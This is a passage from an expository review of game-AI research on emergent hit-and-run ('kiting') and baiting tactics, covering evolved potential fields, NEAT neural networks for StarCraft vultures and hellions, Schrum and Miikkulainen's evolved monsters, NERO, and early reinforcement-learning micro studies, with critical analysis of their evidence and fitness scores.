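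Dubey and colleagues evolved the enemy's controller in the same representation instead of scripting it. They did this over five rounds, with each new opponent coming from a search against the previous one. The fourth, BO4, did best against 1,000 random controllers, so they froze it and used it in the main experiment. BO4 is harder to exploit than a zealot that always chases the nearest vulture, but it doesn't adapt either.

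The main search ran a population of 50 for 75 generations, and the researchers repeated it ten times with different random seeds. Every controller fought in five layouts: two separate clumps, each side in turn surrounded by the other, and two facing formations that then swapped places. Its two scores were averages over the five fights. Over all ten runs, the final front stretched from (0.02, 0.98), where the controller almost always flees, to (1, 0.25), where it destroys the whole enemy force but loses three quarters of its own side's hit points.

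Dubey and colleagues then picked an attacking, a balanced and a fleeing controller and tested each against BO4 in 50 new layouts. In each layout, both sides had identical forces of five to ten vultures and five to ten zealots.

| Controller | Damage done | 1 − damage received | Damage done minus damage received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking | 0.812 | 0.291 | +0.103 |
| Balanced | 0.39 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
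| Fleeing | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0 |

These averages don't look like kiting, which should do a lot of damage and take little. Only the attacking controller did better than BO4. The balanced one did slightly worse than the opponent it had evolved to fight, so the claim that the evolved controllers are robust fits the attacking one best. But the averages don't rule out kiting, because half of each army can't kite and enemy vultures can shoot back at anything that runs. Checking whether the vultures kited the enemy's zealots would require the damage between those two groups, and Dubey and colleagues report only the totals.

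Dubey and colleagues also tested the attacking controller when it was outnumbered. Its five vultures and five zealots destroyed all 15 units of a force controlled by BO4, which had five vultures and ten zealots. The winning side started with 1,200 hit points against 2,000, so it needed much better control than BO4's. The win doesn't show that kiting was the reason, because they also saw zealots shielding the vultures, and good shielding could win such a fight on its own. It is also a single recorded battle against a familiar opponent. Their example of effective kiting is a second recording, against five vultures and 15 zealots, but they don't give the result.

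### Kiting by eye

Any kiting that appeared in these experiments was emergent by the definition used here, because the controllers contain no kiting routine and neither the single score nor the pair of scores rewards distance or retreat. It was also expected, and the designers had supplied part of what it needs by giving the fields distance, health and cooldown as inputs, which they chose because good players pay attention to them. Liu and Louis describe their fields as free of domain knowledge about micro. This is true in the sense that no routine was coded, but the choice of inputs did draw on such knowledge.

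There is less evidence that the behaviour was kiting. Dubey and colleagues report seeing it when they watched the fights, but they don't say in how many of the ten runs it appeared, how often a vulture retreated after a shot, or what they would have counted as a failure to kite. The word "emerge" adds little evidence, because Louis and Liu also use it for the kiting that Liu had coded in the earlier work.

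In the coded routine, the wait after each shot shows whether units kite, so nobody has to watch them play. A wait of 1 frame means kiting, and a wait of 12 mostly means standing and firing. The potential fields are much harder to interpret because they depend on 106 interacting numbers. In *Comparing Three Approaches to Micro in RTS Games*, Dubey and Louis place them between the coded routine, which is easy to understand, and neural networks, which are opaque. Recordings of play are the natural way to check the fields for kiting, though they can mislead.

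The main difficulty is timing, because the cooldown in the equations that Louis and Liu give for the thirteen fields is always that of another unit. When a vulture is alone against a zealot, the fields would exert the same forces on it whether or not it had just fired, apart from the effect of the zealot's lost health. Yet by Liu and Louis's account, the fields push a vulture away while its own weapon reloads and draw it back when the weapon is ready, which would be kiting in the full sense.

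It could get the timing indirectly, but not very well. Vultures that stay together and fire together also reload together, so a companion's cooldown is a fair guide to one's own. However, the resulting force points towards or away from the companion, which may not be the way to safety. An enemy's cooldown gives a force in a useful direction, but a zealot's cooldown starts only after it attacks, so it never changes if the vultures kite perfectly and the zealots never get to attack. The influence map might also provide some timing information, if it includes the vulture's own cooldown.

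Alternatively, the vultures may not have timed their movements to the reload at all. Units in FastEcslent take time to speed up and turn, so a vulture steered only by the pull and push in the example above would overshoot the balance point at 250, swing back and overshoot again, moving in and out of range and firing whenever it could. This would look like hit and run on screen, but the rhythm would come from the vulture's inertia, not the reload. Plotting each vulture's distance from the enemy alongside its firing times would show which of the two had evolved.

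### What the simulator makes easy

In FastEcslent, unlike StarCraft, units can fire in any direction while moving. The stop length w in the inequality from the first section is therefore zero, and a vulture with speed 64 can stay ahead of a zealot with speed 40 for ever. In open space, the simplest good plan against a single zealot is to retreat at the zealot's speed, keep it just within range, and shoot backwards whenever the weapon is ready. This is close to what the steppe archers did, and it doesn't need the turn, halt and return that players have to practise.

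The listed weapon ranges are stranger. All three field studies give the vulture a range of 256 and the zealot 224, yet describe the zealot as a short-ranged melee unit. The gap is much wider in StarCraft, where the unit table in Blizzard's *Terran Strategy* lists the vulture's range as 5 and Blizzard's matching Protoss table lists the zealot's as 1.

If the zealot's range is really 224, it is practically a ranged unit, and the vulture can shoot it safely only from a band 32 units wide, an eighth of the vulture's range. In StarCraft, the band is four fifths of the vulture's range. Staying inside the narrower band would take precise control, but the tactic would be closer to outranging an enemy than to hitting and running.

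The figure is probably a mistake. Blizzard's tables also list each unit's sight range, which is 8 tiles for the vulture and 7 for the zealot. A StarCraft map tile is 32 pixels wide, so these ranges are 256 and 224 pixels. Someone seems to have copied them into the row for weapons. It is less clear which range the simulator used in the fights, but three vultures killed 26 of 30 zealots without taking damage, which is more plausible if the zealots had to come close to attack.

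Other entries in the table are also doubtful. With a cooldown of 1.1 seconds, eight vultures would need about 109 seconds to fire the 100 volleys required to kill 100 zealots. But Liu and Louis stopped their battles after about 75 seconds, and their best controller still did at least 99.5 percent of the possible damage. Either the cooldown isn't in seconds or the table doesn't describe the fights. The vulture also has a shorter cooldown than the zealot in FastEcslent, at 1.1 against 1.24, whereas in StarCraft its cooldown is longer, at 30 against 22.

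Running the evolved controllers in StarCraft would best show how much of this matters. Liu did that with the coded routine, after evolving its parameters in SeaCraft, another of the laboratory's simulators. SeaCraft cut a search from 21 hours to nine minutes, and the parameters worked in StarCraft unchanged, with very little loss. Dubey and colleagues left the same test of the fields, in StarCraft II, for future work. The fields set only a unit's direction and speed, so a StarCraft controller would also need a way to determine when the unit should stop and shoot. Gajurel and colleagues, in the same laboratory, gave their neural networks an output that switches between moving and attacking.

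## Neural networks evolved from simple beginnings

Gajurel and colleagues dropped both the coded routine and the potential fields, and evolved a neural network that starts with no formula for approaching or avoiding anything. The network has an output for switching between moving and attacking, which let them look for kiting in StarCraft II itself as well as in a simulator.

A neural network consists of nodes joined by weighted connections. A node multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a fixed range, here 0 to 1. Researchers who evolve networks often fix the wiring in advance and evolve only the weights, but Gajurel and colleagues evolved both.

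### How NEAT grows a network

They used NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002) introduced in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*. Researchers still use the method. In *Learning Dark Souls Combat Through Pixel Input With Neuroevolution*, O'Connor and Parker (2025) evolved fighters that beat the first boss of Dark Souls in up to 35 percent of attempts. *Emergent Charging Coordination in Electric Delivery Fleets* (2026) applies NEAT to charging delivery vehicles.

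In the original version of NEAT, every network begins with its inputs connected directly to its outputs and no hidden nodes. Its genome is a list of connections. Each entry gives the two nodes joined, the connection's weight, whether it is switched on, and an innovation number, a serial number that NEAT assigns when the connection first appears.

Most mutations only nudge the weights, but two kinds make the network bigger. One adds a connection with a random weight between two unconnected nodes. The other puts a new node in the middle of an existing connection. NEAT switches off the old connection and adds two new ones, one leading into the new node with a weight of 1 and one leading out with the old connection's weight. The network behaves almost as it did before, and later mutations can make the new node useful.

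Crossover is awkward with networks because two parents can do the same job with their parts in a different order. If one parent lists its hidden nodes as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A, their child may get C, B, C and lack A. NEAT avoids this by lining up connections that have the same innovation number and so descend from the same mutation. The child takes each matching connection from either parent at random and takes the unmatched ones from the fitter parent.

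A new node or connection usually lowers the score at first, because evolution hasn't yet tuned its weights. To give it time, NEAT sorts the population into species of similar networks. It measures the distance between two networks as

δ = c₁E/N + c₂D/N + c₃W.

E counts the unmatched connections that are newer than any in the other network, and D counts the remaining unmatched connections. N is the number of genes in the larger genome, W is the average difference in weight between matching connections, and the researcher sets the three coefficients. Two networks belong to the same species if δ is below a threshold. NEAT then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species, so a large species can't easily crowd out a small one that has a promising new part.

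Stanley and Miikkulainen checked that NEAT's networks grow when a task requires it. They used XOR, a small logic problem in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network needs at least one hidden node to solve it. NEAT solved it in all 100 runs, with averages of 32 generations and 2.35 hidden nodes.

The vulture networks probably stayed small. Their 40 inputs and three outputs allow 120 direct connections. Gajurel and colleagues gave each connection a 20 percent chance of being present at the start, so a network began with about 24. They set the chance of adding a node at 1 percent. Over 100 generations, a line of descent would gain about one node at most, unless selection strongly favoured networks with more.

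### Forty inputs and three outputs

All five vultures run the same network, but each feeds it inputs calculated from its own position. The space around each vulture has four quadrants, and a circle at the vulture's attack range splits each quadrant in two, making eight regions.

| Input | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Enemy units in each region | 8 |
| Average distance of the enemies in each region | 8 |
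| Friendly units in each region | 8 |
| Average distance of the friendly units in each region | 8 |
| Distance to the north, south, east and west edges of the map | 4 |
| The unit's own cooldown | 1 |
| The unit's own health | 1 |
| Whether it is now attacking or moving | 1 |
| The network's previous attack-or-move output | 1 |

The network always has 40 inputs, however many zealots there are, because it receives counts and averages instead of a separate entry for each unit.

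Two of the outputs give the point the vulture should move to, as distances east or west and north or south. If the third output is above 0.5, the vulture attacks, and otherwise it moves. Gajurel (2019), in *Neuroevolution for Realtime Strategy Game Micromanagement*, a master's thesis that extends the paper, explains that an attacking unit picks the nearest enemy in range and fires if its weapon is ready. The choice of target is therefore programmed, while evolution determines where the vulture moves and when it switches between moving and attacking.

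In principle, a network can do this without any hidden nodes. In an invented example, let n be the share of the zealots within the vulture's range and τ the fraction of the cooldown that remains. Suppose the connections from the enemy counts within range to the attack output have weight 1, and the connection from the cooldown has weight −5. The attack output then rises above 0.5 whenever

n − 5τ > 0.

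With 10 of 25 zealots in range, n is 0.4, so the vulture attacks when less than 8 percent of the cooldown remains and moves the rest of the time. A few more connections can make it move away from quadrants with zealots in range and towards zealots that are out of range, which together with the attack timing produces kiting.

The example works because the inputs already contain the information a kiting unit needs most. They include the unit's own cooldown, which the potential fields lacked, and they separate enemies it can hit from enemies it can't. Evolution still had to connect these inputs in the right way. At the start, only about one network in five would have had a direct connection from the cooldown to the attack output, and that connection could have had the wrong sign.

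### What the score rewards

At the end of a fight, Gajurel and colleagues calculated the fitness as

F = Z₀ + V − Z,

where Z₀ is the zealots' total hit points at the start, V is what the vultures have left and Z is what the zealots have left. Suppose five vultures meet 25 zealots, kill 20 of them, leave the other five unhurt and lose one vulture, while the other four take no damage. With 100 hit points per zealot and 80 per vulture, the fitness is

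2,500 + 320 − 500 = 2,320,

or 80 percent of the maximum of 2,900.

The term Z₀ only keeps the score from going negative. With or without it, the formula ranks controllers by damage done minus damage received. It therefore has the same problem as the single score in the potential-field work. Vultures that run away and never fire score 400, more than the 200 scored by vultures that stand still, kill two zealots and die.

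Once the vultures can kill many zealots, their own survival has little effect on the score. Losing all five lowers it by 400 points out of 2,900. Gajurel and colleagues note this bias towards damage done and suggest multiplying the vultures' hit points by a balancing factor, but they kept the simple formula because it worked well enough.

### How well the networks fought

In the simulator, each network controlled five vultures in ten training battles against 10, 15, 20 or 25 zealots, and its fitness was the sum of its scores. The two sides started in diagonally opposite groups, side by side, with one side surrounding the other, or at random positions. The zealots were scripted to chase the nearest vulture and attack when it was in range. Gajurel and colleagues evolved a population of 50 networks for 100 generations and repeated the search ten times.

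The best network of each run reached 96 percent of the maximum fitness on average and took about 80 generations to appear. The maximum is 22,500 points for ten battles with 185 zealots in total, so the average shortfall was about 900 points. That equals nine surviving zealots if the vultures took no damage, or less than a quarter of the vultures' hit points if every zealot died. Five stationary vultures would kill only about two of 25 zealots by calculation, so it's hard to see how the networks could have scored this well without some form of kiting.

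Gajurel and colleagues then ran NEAT again in StarCraft II, starting from new networks. StarCraft II has no vultures in its standard armies, so they used hellions, which are also fast and fragile and can hit several enemies with one attack. The game runs much more slowly than the simulator, even at top speed, so with 15 machines working for 24 hours, they had time for only three training battles per network, against 15, 20 and 25 zealots. The best networks averaged 88 percent of the maximum, and their hellions also kited.

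The 2018 paper's introduction understates this result. It reports that the hellions killed "close to a majority" of the 25 zealots, while Gajurel's thesis reports close to 90 percent. The fitness score fits the thesis better. To score 88 percent over the three training battles, the hellions must have removed at least 85 percent of the zealots' hit points, even if they took no damage.

It's less clear why the hellions did worse than the vultures. Their match-up is easier in theory, since by the inequality for endless kiting a hellion can stop for 0.84 in each cooldown and a vulture for only 0.46. Gajurel and colleagues suggest three causes, which they didn't test separately: fewer training battles, a more complex game, and a different program controlling the zealots.

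In their introduction, Gajurel and colleagues make a much bolder claim for the simulator, that five vultures eliminated 25 zealots without taking any damage. The results were weaker in tests on new battles, where the researchers set five vultures against every number of zealots from 1 to 30, in six starting layouts, and averaged ten fights for each combination. The vultures killed all the zealots only when there were about 13 or fewer. Against larger groups, some zealots survived, up to six on average, and the average number of surviving vultures fell as low as two.

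Both accounts can be true if the introduction describes a particularly good fight. University of Nevada, Reno's *Neuroevolution of RTS Micro in Starcraft II*, a page of videos from the project, lists a recording of this match-up. But a flawless win over 25 zealots wasn't typical. Each fight had a time limit, so some zealots may have survived only because time ran out. That doesn't explain the lost vultures, though, so the zealots must have caught some of them.

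The test results are still impressive. Even if a fight against 30 zealots ended with six zealots and two vultures alive, the vultures had killed 24 zealots and lost three vultures. The scores also fell gradually as the number of zealots rose, as one would expect from a general tactic.

As in the potential-field studies, the evidence for kiting comes from watching the fights, and Gajurel and colleagues don't say how many of the ten runs produced it. The timing would be easier to check with these networks, because the third output shows at every moment whether a unit is trying to attack or move.

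### One zealot fewer

Gajurel and colleagues had first tried training on a single battle. The networks did well in that battle, but their performance could jump up or down when the number of zealots changed by one. In one case, removing one zealot made the vultures do significantly worse, although the fight should have become easier.

The networks had probably overfitted, like the potential fields that Liu and Louis trained on one layout. Removing one zealot changes the counts and average distances in the inputs. The vultures then turn at slightly different moments, the remaining zealots follow them along different paths, and within seconds the fight no longer resembles the one in training.

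Reinforcement learning has the same problem. *SMACv2* (2022) examines the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. The researchers trained some agents that received only their own ID number and the time step, so they could not react to the enemy. These agents did worse overall than agents with normal inputs, but they learned a good policy on all but four maps. They did well on a map that sets two colossi, which are long-range walkers, against 64 zerglings, which are small, fast melee units. A few ranged units can therefore do well against a crowd in a fixed battle by following a memorised schedule.

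The same kind of overfitting occurs outside games. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots in one fixed environment with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. The robots' scores kept rising in that environment but stayed lower in environments with a different mass, friction or gravity.

Training on ten battles solved much of the problem for the vultures. *SMACv2* goes further by randomising the units' types, positions and health, as *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The vultures' tests varied only the number of zealots and the units' starting positions. Gajurel and colleagues write that the networks coped with different numbers of vultures, but every test used five. The zealots always followed the same script, at the same speed and on open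 ground, so the tests don't show whether a network would adapt to an enemy it couldn't outrun.

In StarCraft II, the hellions did well when the two sides started diagonally or side by side, but worse when zealots surrounded them or the starting positions were random. Their training had included a random battle but none in which they were surrounded. Gajurel reports that they did learn to escape corners and handle the edges of the map, where a crowd of zealots could otherwise trap them.

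### A tactic the designers hoped for

Gajurel and colleagues describe kiting in their methods section and write that they are trying to evolve networks that can perform similar tactics. In their conclusion, they write that the hellions' kiting met their expectations. Gajurel explains the uneven numbers by saying that putting a few ranged units against many melee units "forces the ranged units to develop a strategy to win".

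The kiting was still emergent, since nobody had coded a retreat or rewarded units for keeping their distance. The designers supplied an opponent that chased predictably, units fast enough to escape it, and inputs that suited the tactic. Evolution found the movements and the timing within those limits.

Gajurel's later experiments suggest that the match-up mattered a lot. They used almost the same network design for mixed armies, with 15 zealots and five stalkers on each side, and scored damage done and damage received separately. At one end of the final Pareto front, the evolved army destroyed the whole enemy force but lost 90 percent of its hit points. At the other end, it did 80 percent of the possible damage and lost 65 percent of its hit points. Gajurel doesn't report any kiting in these fights, and the heavy losses suggest there was little. The searches were also much smaller, with 20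 networks and 20 generations, so the choice of units may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What the retreat routine was worth

NEAT had produced hit-and-run play in StarCraft five years earlier, but with much more help from the designers. Zhen and Watson (2013), in *Neuroevolution for Micromanagement in the Real-Time Strategy Game Starcraft*, gave each unit a network with only two outputs, fight and retreat, and the unit took the action with the larger output. The inputs, which Zhen and Watson chose with hit and run in mind, were the unit's cooldown, health and weapon range, the enemy's weapon range, and the numbers of allies and enemies in range.

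Fighting meant attacking the weakest enemy in range. *Neuroevolution for Micromanagement in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Zhen, 2014) describes the retreat routine in detail. The routine added up a push away from every enemy, stronger for nearer enemies, and a push away from the nearest obstacle, then moved the unit a fixed distance in the resulting direction. Because the routine chose the direction, the network only had to learn when to retreat.

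Zhen later removed this routine but kept the fight routine, partly to see whether a network could learn the behaviour. The new network received information about enemies in eight directions and had an output for each direction the unit could move. In both versions, twelve dragoons fought twelve zealots controlled by StarCraft's built-in AI.

| Dragoons against zealots, with NEAT | Coded retreat | Network chooses the direction |
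|---|---|---|
| Average win rate over the first 300 matches | 97.59% | 12.39% |
| Average number of matches before a streak of ten wins | 4.15 | 16.27 |

The first row measures evolution that changed the networks after every match, including wins. Without the coded retreat, the win rate collapsed, and longer runs of 10,000 matches didn't help. Zhen points out that a network with the wrong mapping can send a retreating unit straight towards the enemy, which the coded routine prevents.

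For the second row, Zhen paused evolution after each win and resumed it only after a loss. The dragoons could then learn to hit and run without the routine, but this took about four times as many matches. They retreated in the right situations, though not always in the best direction. The routine therefore made good play easier to find and much easier to keep.

In Zhen's experiments, the entire population was twelve networks, each controlling one of the twelve dragoons on the field. The algorithm scored each network on one match and then replaced some of them. Gajurel and colleagues used 50 networks, tested each in several battles, and carried the best fifth over to the next generation. A vulture network that kited well was therefore much less likely to be lost because of one bad fight.

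Scoring each unit separately also produced a tactic that Zhen and Watson hadn't planned. Some units evolved to retreat when the enemy first appeared and to come back once their allies were fighting. They took less damage than the units that attacked immediately, so they scored higher and left more offspring. The habit spread until no unit stayed to fight and the side lost. Evolution then favoured fighters again, and the cycle restarted. Gajurel's vultures couldn't gain an advantage over one another this way, because all five ran the same network and shared one score.

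## Evolved monsters that lure a player and retreat

Schrum and Miikkulainen (2008), at the University of Texas at Austin, also found a conflict between a unit's own score and the success of its side, this time in a game without guns. In *Constructing Complex NPC Behavior via Multi-Objective Neuroevolution*, they evolved neural networks for groups of computer-controlled monsters (non-player characters, or NPCs) that fight a player armed with a bat. In preliminary runs, they scored each monster on the damage it did itself. The monsters competed for hits and the group did badly, so the researchers switched to a score that also rewards monsters for helping. They wanted characters that could change between attack and defence, and were not specifically trying to evolve kiting.

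### A player with a bat

The monsters have no weapons and hurt the player by touching it. Each touch takes 10 of the player's 100 hit points, knocks the player back and cancels any swing of its bat. When the player regains control, it faces the monster that hit it. A blow from the bat takes 10 of a monster's 50 hit points. Each trial lasts 900 time steps and starts with up to 15 monsters at random positions around the player on an endless plane.

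The monsters and the player move at the same speed, so by the inequality in the first section, a lone monster can't keep kiting a player that chases it.

Three scripts of increasing difficulty controlled the player. The spinning player turned on the spot while swinging. The alternating player spun for a while and then walked forward. The chasing player always moved forward and turned towards the nearest monster in front of it. The next script was introduced once the monsters consistently killed the player at least once per trial, took fewer than two blows each, and survived nearly to the end.

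### Three scores or one

Each monster had three scores: damage received, time alive and an assist bonus. Whenever the player took damage, every monster within a small radius earned 10 points, and the one that had touched the player earned one more point.

The networks grew by mutation much as in NEAT, but without crossover or species. Each parent produced one mutated clone, and the better half of parents and clones survived. Schrum and Miikkulainen compared two ways of choosing that half. One was a variant of NSGA-II, the algorithm that the Nevada group later used to evolve Pareto fronts of vulture controllers. The other converted each of the three scores to a z-score (the number of standard deviations from the population's average), then added them with weights of 2 for the assist bonus, 1 for damage received and 0.5 for time alive. They ran each method 30 times for 300 generations, with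 a population of 45 monsters.

| Scripted player | Runs that beat it, separate scores | Runs that beat it, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning | 30 | 27 |
| Alternating | 30 | 21 |
| Chasing | 26 | 16 |

Separate scores clearly worked better overall than the weighted sum, but much of the difference arose before the monsters met the chasing player, the only one that required baiting. Of the runs that reached this player, 26 of 30 succeeded with separate scores and 16 of 21 with the weighted sum, a much smaller difference.

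### Retreating, baiting and charging

Against the spinning player, the monsters learned to wait just outside the bat's reach, rush in when the player's back was turned, and retreat at once. They also knocked the player back and forth between them. Because the player turns to face whichever monster hit it, it flies backwards towards the monsters on the other side, which can hit it again before it swings.

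This didn't work against the chasing player. The monster in front ran away, the player followed it, and the other monsters followed the player. At equal speeds, nobody caught anybody. The monsters broke the stalemate by using the one in front as bait. It turned slightly as it backed away, and the player turned to follow it. That let the player gain on the bait, but it also let the monsters behind gain on the player and attack.

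A little geometry explains why the trade can pay. Suppose the bait runs in a wide circle of radius R at speed v, and the player follows at a distance d, always heading straight for it. The bait's direction then differs from the line between them by an angle α, where roughly

sin α = d/R,

and the player gains on the bait at a rate of

v(1 − cos α).

The same formulas give the rate at which a monster gains on the player, with the monster's distance from the player in place of d. If R is 50, the player is 10 behind the bait and the other monsters are 25 behind the player, the player gains on the bait at about 2 percent of running speed and the monsters gain on the player at about 13 percent. The monsters gain faster because they are farther back and can cut off more of the curve. Both gains slow as the gaps close, so the player may still reach the bait first. Schrum and Miikkulainen did see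 baits take damage.

In some runs the monsters learned to charge instead. If the player steps forward after being hit, the same monster can rush in again and cancel the player's next swing. Charging monsters did more damage than baiting ones but also took more damage. Some of the most effective populations contained both baiters and chargers.

Schrum and Miikkulainen recognised these tactics by watching the fights. They write that baiting and charging appeared mainly in the runs with separate scores, but they don't say how many runs produced each tactic. In *Multi-objective Neuroevolution of NPCs*, a web page that accompanies recordings of the fights, Schrum (2008) describes what to look for but doesn't give these numbers either.

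Baiting counts as emergent because no part of the controller or the score was written specifically to produce it, though the assist bonus encouraged it. A bait that is close enough when another monster strikes earns 10 points, one fewer than the attacker. Schrum and Miikkulainen included this bonus because nearby monsters distract the player and create openings for others. They compare baiting to altruism in animals, but the bait gives up little because its reward is so close to the attacker's.

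### How a reckless monster survives

Separate scores matter most when nearly every monster has learned to run away. Suppose 44 of 45 monsters avoid the player throughout, and one hits the player once before being killed with the bat. With separate scores, the attacker survives selection because it has the highest assist bonus, so no other monster can equal or beat it on all three scores. The cautious monsters do better on the other two scores, so many of them survive selection as well.

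Schrum and Miikkulainen argue that the weighted sum would eliminate this attacker, because the penalty for dying would outweigh the reward for the hit. With their own weights, that isn't always true. When one member of a population of 45 differs from 44 identical ones, it is always √44, or about 6.6, standard deviations from the average. The attacker's total is therefore

2 × 6.6 − 1 × 6.6 − 0.5 × 6.6 = +3.3,

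which puts it first. But if two of the cautious monsters happen to be close to the player at the moment of the hit, they each earn 10 points for it. The attacker's bonus then stands out less, at 4.0 standard deviations, and its total falls to about −2, the lowest in the population. With equal weights it would come last even without the bystanders. Under the weighted sum, then, a promising attacker can live or die depending on who was standing nearby.

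Because the attacker survives, evolution has time to improve it. A mutated clone that lands the same hit but takes one fewer blow scores better on damage received and no worse on the bonus, so it tends to replace its parent. Over many such replacements, a suicidal rush can become a strike followed by a retreat. A cautious monster can arrive at the same tactic if a mutation makes it dart in once when the player's back is turned. In the Nevada experiments, cowards and berserkers could also produce offspring together, but here each lineage could combine attack and retreat only through mutation.

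Keeping both types in the population doesn't guarantee that the mixture appears. In the doctoral dissertation *Evolving Multimodal Behavior Through Modular Multiobjective Neuroevolution*, Schrum (2014) returned to the bat game with teams of four identical monsters and only the chasing player. In 30 runs with ordinary NSGA-II, the same population often contained both reckless and cowardly monsters. Some runs developed decent coordinated attacks, but Schrum saw no baiting in them.

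Baiting was common when Schrum switched off any score on which the population was already doing well enough. For example, if most monsters have learned to avoid damage, selection ignores damage received until they start getting hurt again, so a monster can take risks in the meantime without being at a disadvantage. Two versions of this method, with 30 runs each, produced significantly better combinations of scores than ordinary NSGA-II.

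It isn't clear why ordinary NSGA-II produced baiting in 2008 but not in these runs. The 2008 monsters had practised against easier players and received the assist bonus, and either difference could have helped.

In the later experiment, Schrum judged baiting less efficient than other tactics because drawing the player into position takes time and puts the bait at risk. The best team's monsters instead approached at an unusual angle and struck the player's left side, which is safer because the bat starts its swing from the right. They killed the player five times per trial without taking any damage.

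Another team's monster came closer to kiting's pattern of alternating attack and retreat. It rushed at the player, backed off while the player's bat swung past, and rushed in again at the end of the swing. Unlike a kiting unit, which backs off while its own weapon reloads, this monster timed its retreat to the player's weapon.

### Baiting without the bonus

Schrum and Miikkulainen's follow-up to the 2008 study, *Evolving Multi-modal Behavior in NPCs*, is better evidence that baiting can emerge without a reward for helping. It replaced the assist bonus with a score for the damage dealt by the whole team. Four monsters, controlled by copies of one network, fought a player who chased them, and the player's speed rose in steps from zero to match theirs. The same network also had to handle a second task, in which the monsters kept a player without a bat surrounded.

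Half of the runs used ordinary networks. In the other half, a mutation could add a new set of movement outputs and a node that rated that set. At each moment, the highest-rated set controlled the monster. Four of the ten runs with this mutation met all the targets at full speed, compared with two of the ten without it, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Baiting appeared in all four successful runs with the mutation. In one of the networks, one set of outputs controlled the monster while it chased, and two other sets controlled it while it baited. This is better evidence than a recording alone because it shows that the network handled the two roles differently.

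The ordinary networks that counted as successful were less convincing. In one team, three monsters followed the player while the fourth ran away, and no one was ever hit. Baiting has to break this stalemate. Another team baited the player clumsily, and the followers ended up in front of the player. They killed the player once, but all four monsters died. Both teams could pass because the targets applied to the population's average on each score, so a team could fail badly on one score if other teams made up for it.

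The inputs made the division of roles easier to evolve. Each monster received a signal when it was in front of the player, which it needed to choose between baiting and chasing. Another input gave the direction of its teammates. The 2008 monsters could not sense one another's positions, so their teamwork depended on each responding to the player.

### Running away backwards

The weighted sum in the bat game came from NERO (NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives), an earlier game from the same university. In NERO, people train teams of robots to fight. *Evolving Neural Network Agents in the NERO Video Game* (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005) describes how the trainer places enemies and walls on a field and sets sliders that reward or punish behaviours such as approaching an enemy or hitting a target. A version of NEAT then replaces one of the worst robots every few moments while the trainer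 watches.

In one exercise, a person steered an enemy towards the robots with a joystick, and the robots lost points for being too close to it. They learned to run away backwards, which let them keep shooting as they fled. This looks more like kiting than anything the monsters did, but the designers had supplied more of the behaviour. Besides penalising closeness, they had written a script that pointed the gun at a nearby enemy when a network chose to fire (Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen, 2005, *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*). Evolution made the robots face the enemy while retreating. The paper doesn't report that the robots timed their movements to a reload, so this is better described as a fighting retreat than as kiting.

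Retreating wasn't especially effective either. In ten battles against a team trained simply to approach and shoot, the retreating team won three, lost six and drew one. The battles took place in a walled pen, and the retreating robots ran to a corner. If they assembled there in time, they could ambush their pursuers, but more often they got trapped.

The team that won the first NERO tournament had trained against a rotating gun turret with its back to a wall. Its robots learned to stay close, fire when the turret turned away and back off quickly when it turned towards them. They beat the approach-and-shoot team in all ten battles. The monsters later found much the same solution against the spinning player.

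### Is luring a form of kiting?

Baiting is not kiting by the definition used here, because the monsters neither attack from a distance nor wait for a weapon to reload. Both tactics exploit an enemy that always chases the nearest target, since it spends its time running instead of hitting and others can control where it runs. A kiting vulture alternates between luring and shooting, whereas one monster lures the enemy while the others attack.

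That division lets baiting work without an advantage in speed or range, but it requires at least two attackers and an enemy that keeps following the bait. If the player turned to fight the monsters behind it, the baiting would fail. A zealot, by contrast, gains much less by switching from one vulture to another, since it is too slow to catch either.

Players can also lure and kite at the same time. In Blizzard's advice for fighting zealots, some vultures run while others shoot from afar. A score for the whole fight would not separate the contributions of the two tactics. To separate them, an observer would have to record which vulture fired each shot and which one the zealots were chasing at the time.

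## Hit and run learned by trial and error in StarCraft

Like evolution, reinforcement learning has produced hit and run in StarCraft, often against the same zealots. The tactic therefore seems to depend more on the units and their scripted enemies than on how evolution searches. But the designers of learning agents differed in how much of the tactic they supplied.

### From two actions to nine

*Applying reinforcement learning to small scale combat in the real-time strategy game* (Wender and Watson, 2012), one of the earliest attempts, compared several learning algorithms on an agent that chose between fighting and retreating. The agent controlled one strong unit against several weak ones and, like Zhen and Watson's first networks a year later, only had to learn when to retreat. Some of the algorithms passed late rewards back to earlier actions. Wender and Watson's long-term aim, given in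 *Integrating Case-Based Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Game Micromanagement* (2014), is an agent with the same actions and information as a human player.

*Multiagent Bidirectionally-Coordinated Nets* (Peng, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes BiCNet, a system that controls a squad and has no retreat action. Its linked neural networks let units pass information to one another before they act. For each unit, BiCNet outputs an angle, a distance and the probability of attacking instead of moving. The basic reward at each step is the average health the enemies lose minus the average health the squad loses, with no term for distance or retreat.

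Peng and colleagues show, in four consecutive images, three marines (infantry with guns) using a hit-and-run tactic they learned against one zealot. They describe the tactic as moving away when under attack and fighting back when safe. That isn't quite kiting, because a marine could follow this rule while ignoring its cooldown, by running while the zealot chases it and shooting while the zealot chases another marine. Four dragoons similarly took turns running from an ultralisk, a huge melee unit, while the others shot it. This is closer to the baiting that Schrum and Miikkulainen's monsters evolved.

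The network's estimates of future reward are better evidence than the images. In a fight against a strengthened zergling, the estimates were high when the marines shot from a safe distance and low when the zergling had closed in, so the network had learned that distance was valuable. But Peng and colleagues call their analysis of the tactics qualitative, and their table of win rates doesn't include the fight against the zealot.

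*StarCraft Micromanagement with Reinforcement Learning and Curriculum Transfer Learning* (Shao, Zhu and Zhao, 2018) reports hit and run in all its scenarios. Each unit could move a fixed distance in one of eight directions or attack the weakest enemy in range. Its inputs included its own cooldown and health, and the distances to friends, enemies and obstacles in eight sectors. The reward was based on damage dealt and taken. A unit lost a further 10 points when it died and, to encourage teamwork, half a point when it moved in a direction with no other units.

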